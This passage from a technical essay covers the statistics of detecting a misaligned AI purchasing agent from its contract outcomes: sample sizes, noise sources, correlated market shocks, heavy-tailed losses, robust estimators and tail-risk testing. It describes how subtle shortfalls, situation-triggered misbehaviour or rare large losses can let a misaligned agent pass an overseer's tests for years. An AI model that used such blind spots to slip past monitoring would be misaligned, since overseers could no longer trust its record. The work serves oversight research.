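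false alarm rate + probability of a missed detection ≥ ½e^(−K),

where K is the total information in all the contracts, or 0.005N.

The overseer allows error rates of 5% and 20%, which add up to 0.25. For ½e^(−K) to be at most 0.25, K must be at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Dividing by 0.005 gives 138.6, so no test can meet the overseer's requirements with fewer than 139 contracts. This limit applies to every method that uses only the savings, including an AI model trained to detect misalignment from them.

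The practical number, 619, is more than four times as high, largely because the inequality is loose. It has to hold for every pair of distributions with the same information, including pairs that are much easier to tell apart than two normal distributions. A sharper form, also in *How Humans Help LLMs*, raises the minimum to 166, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) replaces the ½ with about 0.69, which raises the minimum to 204. For two normal distributions, one can calculate the smallest possible sum of the two error rates exactly. It falls to 0.25 at 530 contracts, with both rates at 12.5%. The overseer wants fewer false alarms than that and accepts more missed detections, which raises the number from 530 to 619.

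If outcomes are normal with a known standard deviation, comparing their average with a threshold is the best possible test for a fixed number of contracts. A test that is allowed to stop early can need fewer contracts on average. Otherwise, to use fewer contracts, the overseer needs more information from each one.

How the shortfall is spread across tasks also affects how easily it can be detected. Lee proves that if a difference is spread evenly over all kinds of tasks, no way of choosing which tasks to examine substantially improves detection. A concentrated difference is easier to find. For example, an average shortfall of one point might be ten points on one type of goods that makes up a tenth of the contracts, and zero on the others. Within that type, δ is 1, so an overseer who knew which type to check would need only 7 contracts of that type, or about 70 in total. If the overseer had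 to test ten equally common types, each with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 12 contracts of each type would be enough, or 120 in total.

### The loss before detection

While the overseer collects evidence, a misaligned agent keeps costing money. Its total loss over N contracts is Nδσ on average. Inserting the minimum detectable effect, 2.49/√N, gives a total of

2.49σ√N.

On a $50,000 contract, the standard deviation of 10 points is $5,000. The next table shows the smallest shortfall that a test with 80% power can detect, per contract and in total.

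| Settled contracts | Detectable loss per contract | Detectable total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,243 | $124,000 |
| 619 | $500 | $309,000 |
| 2,474 | $250 | $618,000 |
| 10,000 | $124 | $1,243,000 |

With more contracts, the test can detect a smaller average shortfall per contract, but the total loss that can go unnoticed still grows with √N, like the chance variation that Radner's quota had to allow for. After 10,000 contracts, an agent that has cost the company $1.2 million still has a one-in-five chance of passing.

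The table also implies that a subtler agent does more damage before the test is complete. An agent with an effect size of 0.2 costs about $155,000 over the 155 contracts that the test needs. At 0.1 the agent costs twice as much over 619 contracts, and at 0.05 it costs four times as much over 2,474. The damage is inversely proportional to δ, although the subtler agent takes years longer to do it. These totals exclude the contracts signed while the last outcomes are pending, which add $65,000 when δ is 0.1.

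So the overseer can't eliminate undetected loss by choosing a very small effect size. At δ = 0.01, the agent's shortfall costs $26,000 a year, and the test needs almost 62,000 contracts, or about 119 years' worth, to detect it. It would be cheaper to tolerate that shortfall or look for it by other means.

### When outcomes carry no information

As δ approaches zero, the required number of contracts grows without limit. If a misaligned policy produces exactly the same distribution of outcomes as an aligned one, no number of episodes provides any information for telling them apart, and the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1. A test that rejects 5% of aligned agents would also reject 5% of these misaligned ones. The same is true of an agent that would act against the company only in a particular situation, if it is tested before that situation arises.

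Two agents with the same average outcome can still be distinguishable. Arkhangelskiy points out that a test based on a single summary of the outcomes can't detect differences that leave that summary unchanged, however large the sample. For example, an agent that gambles on unreliable suppliers might still save 6% on average, but with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 10. A test of the average would reject it about 9% of the time, no matter how many contracts settled. But each contract contains about 0.038 nats of information, over seven times as much as in the original example, and a test of the spread would reach 80% power with about 90 contracts. The overseer has to think of testing the spread beforehand, and each additional test brings its own false alarms.

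## Measuring the noise and counting independent episodes

The test needs 619 contracts if the savings have a standard deviation of 10 points and are independent of each other. If the standard deviation is 12 points, it needs 891. If the savings rise and fall together, the test may be impossible however many contracts the agent signs.

### Where the variance comes from

Savings vary partly because contracts differ, with some suppliers having generous margins and others having no room to lower their prices. But savings would vary even if the agent could negotiate the same contract again from the start. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several causes of this run-to-run variance, including random choices in the model's output, tool errors, timeouts and changes in outside services. Accounting errors, such as booking a rebate to the wrong contract, add more variance.

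The variances of independent sources add up. Suppose the total of 100 (10 squared) consists of 60 from differences between contracts and 40 from run-to-run luck, including bookkeeping errors. If an agent attempts n tasks r times each, the variance of its average is

60/n + 40/(nr).

With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, this variance is 0.64, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The same 1,000 runs spread over 1,000 different tasks give a variance of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.32 points. The error is smaller because new tasks average out the differences between tasks as well as the luck, whereas repeating a task averages out only the luck. In live purchasing, every contract is a new task that the agent negotiates once, so the overseer needs only the total variance.

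Repeat runs are more useful when two agents attempt the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that run-to-run noise then usually exceeds the remaining task noise. When Wang compared two versions of a model on programming tasks, the task part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run-to-run part. Averaging 36 answers per task would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

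Training is random too, so a developer who follows the same recipe twice gets two somewhat different agents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeatedly trained a language model on coding tests that it could cheat on, and scored each finished model for misaligned behaviour. Five runs of one recipe scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and four runs of another scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Asking each model more questions would measure its score more precisely, but wouldn't show how the next training run would turn out. Nine runs can be split into groups of five and four in only 126 ways, so the paper's test could not give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008.

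For the purchasing overseer, the luck of the training run is part of the agent being tested. That luck becomes noise if the company wants to judge the developer's training method or expects the next version of the agent to perform like this one.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured several of these sources of noise in one experiment, which trained two kinds of small neural network 30 times each to find an object in a grid world. Running each trained network three times on the same maps separated training noise from evaluation noise. About ten training runs of each kind would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates. But when each network was scored only on whether it had "acquired" the task, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred runs.

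The next table shows what reduces each source of error.

| Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | More tasks |
| Luck within a task | More tasks, or more runs of each |
| Random grading errors | More tasks, runs or gradings |
| A grader's consistent bias | Finding and correcting it |
| Differences between training runs | More training runs |
| A market change that affects every episode | More periods, or separate markets |

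### How noisy agents are in practice

In their coding experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate between runs, in percentage points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and a temperature of 0 should in theory remove that randomness.

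| Model | nano-agent, usual temperature | nano-agent, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym, usual temperature | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make any of the agents more consistent. Tiny numerical differences in the computation changed occasional words, and runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length.

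The earlier figure of 36 runs per agent to detect a 1-point difference assumes the median standard deviation, 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough, and with 1.8 points it would take 51. An overseer who borrows the standard deviation from a different agent could easily get the number of runs needed wrong by a factor of several.

These standard deviations also leave out the variance between tasks, because every run used the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of them in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On a new sample of 500 tasks, attempted once each, the standard error would be √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points.

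The share of variance that comes from run-to-run luck depends on the agent and the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports 2,160 runs on each of four tasks, with many different agent configurations. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from luck rather than the configuration. In contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempt 50 computer tasks five times each. It got full marks every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so only two tasks had mixed results. Nearly all the variance was between tasks, so repeating them would add very little information.

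Graders can also add a lot of noise. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a language model as the judge for some of its scores. On those scores, run-to-run luck accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance and the judge's own inconsistency for 5.5% to 37.5%. The paper calls the judge's contribution minimal, which is hard to accept at the upper end of that range.

In robotics, Arkhangelskiy calculated that detecting a 5-point difference between two models takes 600 to 1,500 matched attempts. The lower figure assumes that the models get different results on 10% of attempts, and the higher one assumes 25%. The paper's formula gives about half as many attempts for those inputs, roughly 310 to 780, but even 310 is more than 15 times what most robotics papers collect.

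These figures describe only random noise, but a shift between measuring sessions can be larger. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured how often versions of a language model misbehaved in scenarios that tempt it to commit murder or smuggle out data. In one comparison, the rates of two versions appeared to differ by 0.083, but the difference fell to 0.002 when the researchers measured both together. With their usual 600 samples per model, the difference has a standard error of at most 0.029, so a gap of 0.083 would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

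They also found that an earlier AI grader had reported about twice as many murders as there were, and that the error was larger for some models than for others. Their remedy is to measure the models together where possible, and otherwise to re-measure an unchanged model in every batch as a check. The purchasing overseer can similarly have the accounts department recalculate the savings on some old contracts. If the figures come out half a point lower than before, the accounting has changed, and the agent's contracts aren't comparable with the old record.

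### Contracts that share a shock

If the price of steel rises, the agent saves less on every contract for machine parts, whoever the supplier is. This is a common shock, a change that affects many episodes at once. It makes their outcomes correlated, and the correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that the shock causes.

Suppose all n contracts share one shock. The variance of each saving, σ², then consists of ρσ² from the shock and (1 − ρ)σ² from luck that is specific to the contract. Averaging over n contracts divides the second part by n but leaves the first part unchanged, because the shock is the same for all of them. The variance of the average is therefore

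ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent contracts it would be σ²/n. The extra factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent contracts that would be equally informative:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 619 contracts and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 7.18 and the effective sample size is 86. Adding contracts brings the effective sample size closer to 1/ρ but never above it, so at this correlation any number of contracts gives no more information than 100 independent ones.

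Even a correlation of 0.01 implies a market shock with a variance of 1, and so a standard deviation of one point, which is as large as the misaligned agent's whole shortfall. An overseer who sees savings one point below the standard can't tell whether the agent or the market is responsible, and observing more contracts from the same market doesn't help.

The next table assumes 619 contracts that share one shock. The fourth column shows what happens if the overseer ignores the correlation, and the last shows the power if the overseer lowers the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

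| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the shock (points) | Effective sample size | False alarm rate if ignored | Power if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 619 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 383 | 10% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 86 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 19 | 39% | 11% |

If ρ is above about 0.0016, which corresponds to a shock of 0.4 points, no number of contracts will give the test 80% power.

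Correlations are much higher when episodes share their immediate circumstances. In Arkhangelskiy's robot study, each attempt involved moving about 4.4 objects on average, and the times for objects within an attempt had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. By the formula, 4.4 such objects provide only about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. The correlation was weaker for a simpler measure, whether the robot had finished by a given time, so an overseer has to estimate ρ for the score that the test will use. Shared conditions can also shift the results of a whole batch of attempts. One model's completion rate was 57.8% when the camera and the destination container were on the same side of the robot, but 35.6% when they were on opposite sides.

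### Many copies in one market

A company might deploy ten copies of its agent to collect 100 contracts a week instead of ten. If the contracts were independent, this would cut the signing period from 62 weeks to about six. But copies that buy in the same market at the same time are affected by the same market shocks, so their contracts are not independent.

Suppose that each quarter brings a new, independent shock and that ρ is 0.01 for contracts signed in the same quarter. A single agent signs 130 contracts a quarter, which count as 57 independent ones. The overseer needs the equivalent of 619 independent contracts, which takes 11 quarters. Ten copies sign 1,300 contracts a quarter, but these count as only 93, so the test still takes 7 quarters. Even a million copies would need 7, because one quarter's contracts can't count as more than 100 independent ones. If the ten copies worked in ten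 markets with unrelated shocks, each quarter's contracts would count as about 570, and the copies would finish signing early in the second quarter.

The duration of a shock matters as much as its size. If shocks of the same size lasted only a week, testing a single agent would take 68 weeks, barely longer than with no shocks. Shocks that last a year or more, such as a recession or a new tariff, are the hardest to average out.

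Copies of one agent also tend to react alike. If a supplier finds an argument that wins concessions from one copy, the same argument will probably work on the others, and their savings will all fall in the same month. Copies may bid against each other for the same stock. Both effects raise the correlation above the level the overseer would find in human buyers' records, because human buyers aren't all persuaded by the same argument. A randomised comparison group cancels shocks that affect the agent and the trusted buyer equally, but not those caused by the agent's own behaviour.

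### Checks before and during the test

The overseer can estimate the standard deviation from a pilot of settled contracts. If 50 contracts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true value could plausibly be between 8.4 and 12.5, which means the test could need between about 430 and 960 contracts. With a pilot of 200 contracts, that estimate narrows to between about 510 and 760. The company's past contracts are convenient because they have already settled, but an AI agent's results may vary more or less than those of human buyers. A pilot can also miss rare extreme outcomes that account for much of the variance.

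Fifty contracts from five consecutive weeks can't show whether shocks occur, since all fifty may share the same one. The overseer needs records from many periods, and should check whether the quarterly averages vary more than they would if contracts were independent. At 130 contracts a quarter, the averages would have a standard deviation of 0.88 points with independent contracts and 1.33 points with ρ = 0.01. Eight quarters of records would reveal this difference only about half the time, so a company that sees no sign of shocks in two years of data should still allow for them.

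The analysis itself should group contracts into clusters that share a shock, such as all contracts from one quarter. For each cluster, the overseer adds up the differences between its savings and the overall average. If R₁, R₂ and so on are these totals, and N is the number of contracts, the clustered standard error is

√(R₁² + R₂² + …)/N.

A quarter's total is small when good and bad luck cancel, but a shock that pushes all the savings the same way makes both the total and the standard error large. This method works well only with many clusters. With five quarters, a common correction sets the threshold 2.13 standard errors below 6% instead of 1.645. Ten contracts with one stubborn supplier aren't ten independent pieces of bad luck, so contracts may also need to be clustered by supplier.

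The overseer can also re-estimate the standard deviation during the test without learning which way the result is heading. If the company has a comparison group, an analyst can pool the savings of the agent and the trusted buyer, with the labels hidden, and calculate their standard deviation. This could happen in week 33, for example, when 200 contracts have settled. A one-point gap between two equal groups adds only 0.25 to a variance of 100, so the pooled standard deviation is nearly right whether or not the agent is misaligned. If it is 12 points instead of 10, the overseer increases the planned number of contracts by 44%.

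Without a comparison group, a colleague can calculate the standard deviation of the agent's savings and give the overseer that number but not the average. If savings are normally distributed, the overseer can't infer the average from the standard deviation, so the revision barely affects the false alarm rate. This doesn't work for success-or-failure outcomes. In the late-delivery example, the overseer could infer from a standard deviation of 0.325 instead of 0.300 that the failure rate was 12% rather than 10%, which is what the test is meant to find out.

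## Handling outcomes with heavy tails

So far, we have described all the luck in a contract with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is reasonable when good and bad luck are moderate and mostly cancel over a few hundred contracts. It fails when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are frequent enough to dominate the average. If one contract can lose more than hundreds of others save, the average depends mainly on whether such a contract has occurred yet.

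### Tail index and moments

In many heavy-tailed distributions, the probability of a loss larger than x is roughly proportional to x^(−a) when x is large. The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. A loss above $10 million is 1,000 times rarer than one above $1 million if a is 3, but only about 32 times rarer if a is 1.5. A normal distribution has no tail index, because its tails shrink faster than any power of x.

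The tail index a also determines which moments are finite. The moment of order p is the average of the outcomes' distances from the mean, each raised to the power p, so the variance is the moment of order 2. Moments are finite for p below a and infinite for p above it. The variance is therefore finite when a is 3, but when a is 1.5 the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. When a is below 1, even the mean doesn't exist.

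Every real variance is finite, because no company can lose more than it owns. But a few hundred contracts won't contain any losses near that limit, so they behave as if the variance were infinite.

Liabilities are a typical example of heavy-tailed outcomes. Most claims over faulty parts are small, but one product recall can cost more than all the other claims together. Investments in new companies have a heavy tail of gains, because a few successes bring in most of the money, and a research programme may owe nearly all its value to one project. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) gives financial markets and web advertising as further examples.

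### When a few episodes carry most of the total

They also show how badly an average can behave. They simulated a Pareto distribution, which follows the power law exactly above some minimum value, with a tail index of 1.5 and a mean of 1. The sample average had a mean squared error of 1.54 with 10 observations and still 0.84 with 10,000. If the variance were finite, a thousand times as much data would have cut the error a thousandfold. (The true mean squared error here is infinite at every sample size, so even these two numbers depend on the most extreme of the simulated samples.)

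In this distribution, the largest 1% of outcomes make up 22% of the total. In one of every twenty records of 619 outcomes, the largest outcome alone adds at least 0.28 to the average. An overseer looking for a shift of 0.1 could easily mistake that outcome for a change in the agent.

When outcomes have a heavy upper tail, a record's average is more likely to fall below the true mean than above it, because most records contain fewer extreme outcomes than expected. Even in a long record, this happens about two times in three. If the outcomes are losses, the agent will usually look better than it is.

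### How the number of episodes grows

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, study what an overseer can learn about a mean when only moments up to some order p, between 1 and 2, are finite. The uncertainty about the mean then shrinks in proportion to N^(−(p−1)/p), apart from a logarithmic factor, and a known lower bound shows that no method can shrink it faster. Setting the uncertainty equal to the shortfall δ gives

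N ∝ (1/δ)^(p/(p−1)).

For p = 2 this is the usual 1/δ². For smaller p the standard deviation may not be finite, so δ is instead the shortfall divided by v^(1/p), where v is an upper bound on the moment of order p.

A simple case shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose a misaligned agent is identical to an aligned one except that in each episode it loses an extra amount M with probability q. Its average falls by qM, which must equal δ. In units where v is 1, the loss adds about qM^p to the moment of order p, so qM^p can be at most 1. The rarest loss that satisfies both conditions has q = δ^(p/(p−1)). The overseer must wait about 1/q episodes to see this loss once, and until then the two agents' records look the same.

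| Highest finite moment (p) | Episodes at δ = 0.1, apart from constants | Time at ten a week | Effect of halving δ | Rarest loss that causes the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 weeks | 4 times as many | 10, once in 100 episodes |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 2 years | 8 times as many | 100, once in 1,000 |
| 1.25 | 100,000 | 192 years | 32 times as many | 10,000, once in 100,000 |

The constants are not small. With normal outcomes, the overseer's error rates turn the 100 in the first row into 619.

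### Kappa, a measure for finite samples

These growth rates describe very large samples, and two distributions with the same tail index can behave quite differently over a hundred contracts. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure for samples of realistic size. Let M(n) be the average distance between the total of n outcomes and its expected value. Kappa (κ) is the number for which

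M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ)).

For normally distributed outcomes, κ is 0 and the chance variation in the total grows like √n. If κ is 1, the variation grows as fast as n, so averaging does not reduce the error. The next table gives Taleb's values of κ for totals of 100 outcomes, and the factor by which averaging 100 outcomes reduces the error compared with using one. It compares the Pareto distribution, which has one tail, with Student's t, a symmetric bell-shaped distribution with two.

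| Tail index | κ, Student's t | Error falls by a factor of | κ, Pareto | Error falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (none) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 8.9 | 0.21 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 8.2 | 0.28 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 6.1 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 3.8 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.76 | 2.5 | 0.77 | 2.4 |

Taleb regards the normal approximation as highly unreliable when κ is above 0.15. By that standard, the approximation is highly unreliable for 100 outcomes from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 4, even though the distribution's variance is finite. Distributions without a power-law tail can cause the same problem. The lognormal, a common model for quantities that arise by multiplication, is close to normal when its spread is small but practically indistinguishable from a power law when its spread is large.

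Some of Taleb's other figures look too pessimistic. For a tail index of 3, Taleb says it takes 120 observations from Student's t, or 543 from a Pareto distribution, to match 30 normal ones. Those counts use an approximation steeper than the definition of κ. Calculating directly from the definition and the tabulated values gives roughly 45 and 60. An index of 3 is therefore a nuisance for the overseer, but an index of 1.5 or less changes what is feasible.

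### Small gains and rare large losses

The purchasing agent could have a heavy tail of its own. Suppose it gets lower prices by agreeing that suppliers won't pay for damage caused by faulty parts. We measure each outcome as the difference from an aligned agent's average, in standard deviations of $5,000. The misaligned agent gains 0.05 ($250) on most contracts and loses 100 ($500,000) with probability 0.001, when a faulty part leads to a recall. Its mean is 0.999 × 0.05 − 0.001 × 100, or about −0.05, which costs the company $130,000 a year.

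The probability of no recall in 619 contracts is 0.999^619, or 54%. In that case the agent seems to save 6.5% instead of 6%, and its record beats an aligned agent's record of the same length about four times in five. If ordinary luck still has a standard deviation of 1, the usual test rejects this agent 42% of the time, nearly always because of a recall.

If aligned agents never caused recalls, a single recall would be conclusive evidence of misalignment, as with the double payments earlier. It would take 1,609 contracts, or about three years of signing, to have an 80% chance of seeing at least one.

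But aligned agents probably have some recalls too. Suppose an aligned agent makes the same small gains but has a recall once in 2,000 contracts, so its mean is zero. The usual test with 619 contracts would reject this agent 24% of the time instead of 5%, because a single recall is often enough to trigger a rejection. A proper test has to distinguish a rate of one recall in 2,000 contracts from one in 1,000. That takes about 16,000 contracts, or 31 years, by the formula for success-or-failure outcomes. The information per episode is only 0.00019 nats, 1/26 of that in the original example.

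### Why every test needs some limit on the tails

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test of the average works for every kind of tail. As Wang and Ramdas put the result, a test's power can't exceed its false alarm rate unless some moment above the first has a known limit.

The purchasing example shows why. The misaligned agent from earlier sections has a mean 0.1 standard deviations too low. If it also had a one-in-a-million chance of saving an extra $500 million on each contract, its mean would rise by exactly 0.1 standard deviations and it would meet the standard. Over 619 contracts, there is a 99.94% chance that this saving never occurs and the record is the same as without it. A test that rejects at most 5% of agents that meet the standard can therefore reject at most 5.06% of the original misaligned agents. Making the saving rarer and larger brings this limit closer to 5%.

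An overseer can rule out some outcomes in advance, such as saving $500 million on a $50,000 contract. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) describes two ways around the impossibility. One is to assume known bounds on the outcomes. The other is to assume that the extreme tail has approximately a Pareto shape, so that the observed extremes can be used to guess at larger ones. Wang and Ramdas instead assume limits on moments, which *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (Clerico, 2026) describes as common in sequential work on heavy tails.

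The overseer can trust a rejection on weaker assumptions than it would need to trust a good record. Rejecting an agent for poor savings could be wrong if the record missed some rare large gains, but that risk is limited because a saving can't exceed 100% of the price, or 9.4 standard deviations above the aligned average. A good record could mislead the overseer if it missed rare large losses, which have no comparable limit. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) uses the same asymmetry. It provides a lower limit on the mean for outcomes that can't be negative but may be very large, such as costs.

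### Robust averages and their prices

Robust methods reduce the influence of extreme outcomes so that the rest of the record becomes informative again.

A truncated mean counts every loss larger than some cap as equal to the cap, which biases the estimate. If the moment of order p is at most 1, a cap of B can shift the mean by up to 1/B^(p−1). To keep that shift to no more than 0.05, half the shortfall in our main example, the cap must be at least 20 when p is 2 and at least 400 when p is 1.5. But a high cap leaves much of the noise in the estimate. When p is 1.5, the best compromise is a cap of about 900, and the test could still need around 40,000 contracts in the worst case, compared with the 1,000 estimated from the growth rate alone.

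In the recall example, a cap of 5 would make the misaligned agent's average +0.045. More contracts would only make the overseer more certain of this wrong answer. The average is negative only if the cap is above 50.

Behnamnia and colleagues propose a smoother version for positive outcomes, which gives large values exponentially less weight. In their simulation, it cut the mean squared error to 0.13 with 10 observations and 0.05 with 10,000, far below the errors of the ordinary average. However, it underestimated the mean by about 0.16 at every sample size, and at 10,000 observations this bias caused half of the remaining error. When an overseer applies such an estimator to both the agent's record and the reference record, the biases will cancel only if the two records have similar tails.

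The median of means requires no cap. The overseer divides 620 contracts at random into 20 groups of 31, averages each group, and takes the median of the 20 averages. One enormous loss distorts only one group's average, so it barely moves the median. If outcomes are normally distributed and there are many groups, this method needs up to 57% more contracts than the ordinary average. It also misses the recalls, because a group of 31 has only a 3% chance of containing one. For half the groups to contain a recall, each would need about 700 contracts, or 14,000 in total.

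Catoni's estimator, from a 2012 paper by Olivier Catoni, compresses large deviations gradually. It passes each deviation x from a candidate mean through the function

φ(λx) = log(1 + λx + (λx)²/2) for positive x,

with the mirror image for negative x, and chooses the candidate for which the results add up to zero. The number λ sets the scale at which compression begins. For 619 outcomes with a variance of 1, λ should be about 0.1. A deviation of 1 then counts almost fully, one of 10 counts as 9.2, and one of 100 counts as 41.

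Catoni's estimator helps most when the overseer wants few false alarms. If the overseer knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1, the best general guarantee for an ordinary average of 619 outcomes is a margin of error of 0.18 at 95% confidence and 1.27 at 99.9%. For Catoni's estimator the margins are 0.11 and 0.16, nearly what a standard guarantee for light-tailed outcomes would give. But the overseer must know an upper limit on the variance to use it, and can't get that limit from the record. A pilot of 50 contracts would have a 95% chance of containing no recall, in which case the estimated variance would be about 1 instead of 11.

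### Catoni's estimator over time

An overseer usually checks the results repeatedly and so needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often one looks. Wang and Ramdas build one from Catoni's function. In simulations with data from Student's t distribution with a tail index of 3, Catoni's ordinary interval, recomputed as data arrived, missed the true mean at some point in well over 5% of runs, while the confidence sequence did so in no more than 5%. On normal data, the confidence sequence was about as narrow as the best ones that require light tails, so an overseer who uses it loses little precision if the tails turn out to be light.

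The one-sided test in the same paper takes the form of a running score. If a contract's saving is y standard deviations below the aligned average and the variance is at most 1, the score rises by

φ(λy) − λ²/2.

The overseer rejects the agent if the total ever reaches ln(1/α), which is 3.0 for a false alarm rate of 5%. With λ = 0.1, the amount each contract adds is almost the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from earlier, δy − δ²/2. The misaligned agent in the main example still adds 0.005 per contract on average. Only extreme outcomes count much differently. For example, a loss of 100 adds 4.1 instead of 10.

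Because of that difference, the test will probably never reject the agent in the recall example unless a recall comes early. Between recalls, the agent's small gains lower the score by 0.01 per contract, or about 10 per 1,000 contracts, while the one recall expected in that span adds only 4.1, so the score drifts downward. An overseer who expected rare losses could choose λ = 0.0175, which makes the score rise by 0.0004 per contract on average. The score would then take about 7,000 contracts to reach 3.0, more than four times as many as it takes to wait for a recall when aligned agents have none.

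The method also works when the variance is infinite, provided some lower moment is bounded. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) compares Catoni-style confidence intervals with simpler ones based on the ordinary average. When the bounded moment is of order p = 1.5, tightening the error rate from 5% to 0.1% widens the simpler intervals about 14-fold but only doubles the Catoni-style ones, according to the paper's growth rates. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) applies Catoni's function to many hypotheses at once and lets the required mean and the variance limit depend on the features of each case. A purchasing overseer could use this to set different standards for machine parts and office supplies.

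### When heavy tails do little harm

Heavy tails are a much smaller problem if misalignment makes every contract slightly worse, because the whole distribution then shifts, including the middle, where most of the data are. The overseer can count how many contracts save less than an aligned agent's median. Half of an aligned agent's contracts do, and in the main example a shortfall of 0.1 standard deviations raises this to 54%, whatever the size of the few largest losses.

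The median test needs a number of contracts proportional to 1/δ², even if the variance is infinite. With normal outcomes it needs about 970 contracts, while a test of the average needs 619. If the savings follow Student's t with a tail index of 3, the median test needs about 380, because that distribution puts more outcomes close to the median. It also works for outcomes that have no mean, since it uses only the order of the savings.

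The test's weakness is that it responds to the typical contract. The agent that causes recalls does better than an aligned agent's median on 52% of its contracts, so its misalignment would show up as an improvement. The overseer could run one test on the middle of the distribution and another on the number of very large losses, splitting the 5% false alarm rate between them. The first can finish in a year or two, but the second may take decades because such losses are so rare.

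### Looking for tail failures on purpose

Outside live work, the overseer can concentrate on situations where rare failures are likely or would be especially harmful, instead of waiting for them to occur. Maji (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a method for doing this by replaying 824 recorded trials of an agent handling 70 airline customer-service scenarios. The method gives each scenario an impact score in advance, so that an irreversible payment counts for more than looking something up, and favours scenarios that seem likely to produce harmful failures. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found in that many, compared with 25% when trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew. Because this kind of testing produces failures far more often than ordinary work does, the overseer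 would have to reweight them before comparing the agent with a reference record.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in a chosen worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 10%. Most complete runs never reach the steps that lead to the worst results. The method therefore restarts the process at chosen steps, uses a small pilot to estimate how much each step contributes to uncertainty about the CVaR, and samples the influential steps more often. In a simple game where an agent walks beside a cliff, it reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs that used the same amount of simulation.

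The pilot itself can miss the rare outcome. In one experiment, language models answered a question and then reviewed their answer several times. For two of the six models, the targeted method's error was 38% and 77% larger than the error from sampling all steps equally. Dividing the budget between influential steps and frequently visited ones brought the error below that of equal sampling for all six. The method also requires a process that can restart from any chosen step, which is possible in a simulated negotiation but not in a real one after the supplier has signed the contract.

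For language models, the tester can also make failures more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight the results to estimate harmful-output rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

Testers can also extrapolate from near misses. They score how close each case came to failure, fit a line to the highest scores and extend it to the much larger number of cases expected in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on user messages marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models. Forecasts come out too low when the tail is heavier than the fitted line or when the test set lacks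 a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail fits the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

In purchasing, a natural risk score is the largest liability that each contract leaves with the company. The overseer can read it at signing, without waiting for a recall. But if the agent has bought only office supplies so far, the overseer can learn little from those contracts about the risk of the brake parts it buys next year, even by extrapolating carefully.

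## Testing as results arrive

With the fixed test in our example, the overseer waits until week 75 and then calculates the average saving once. But ten outcomes arrive each week from week 14, and the company would like to stop a bad agent as soon as the evidence allows. The overseer can do this with a test designed for checking the results repeatedly, which the fixed test isn't designed for.

### How repeated looks cause false alarms

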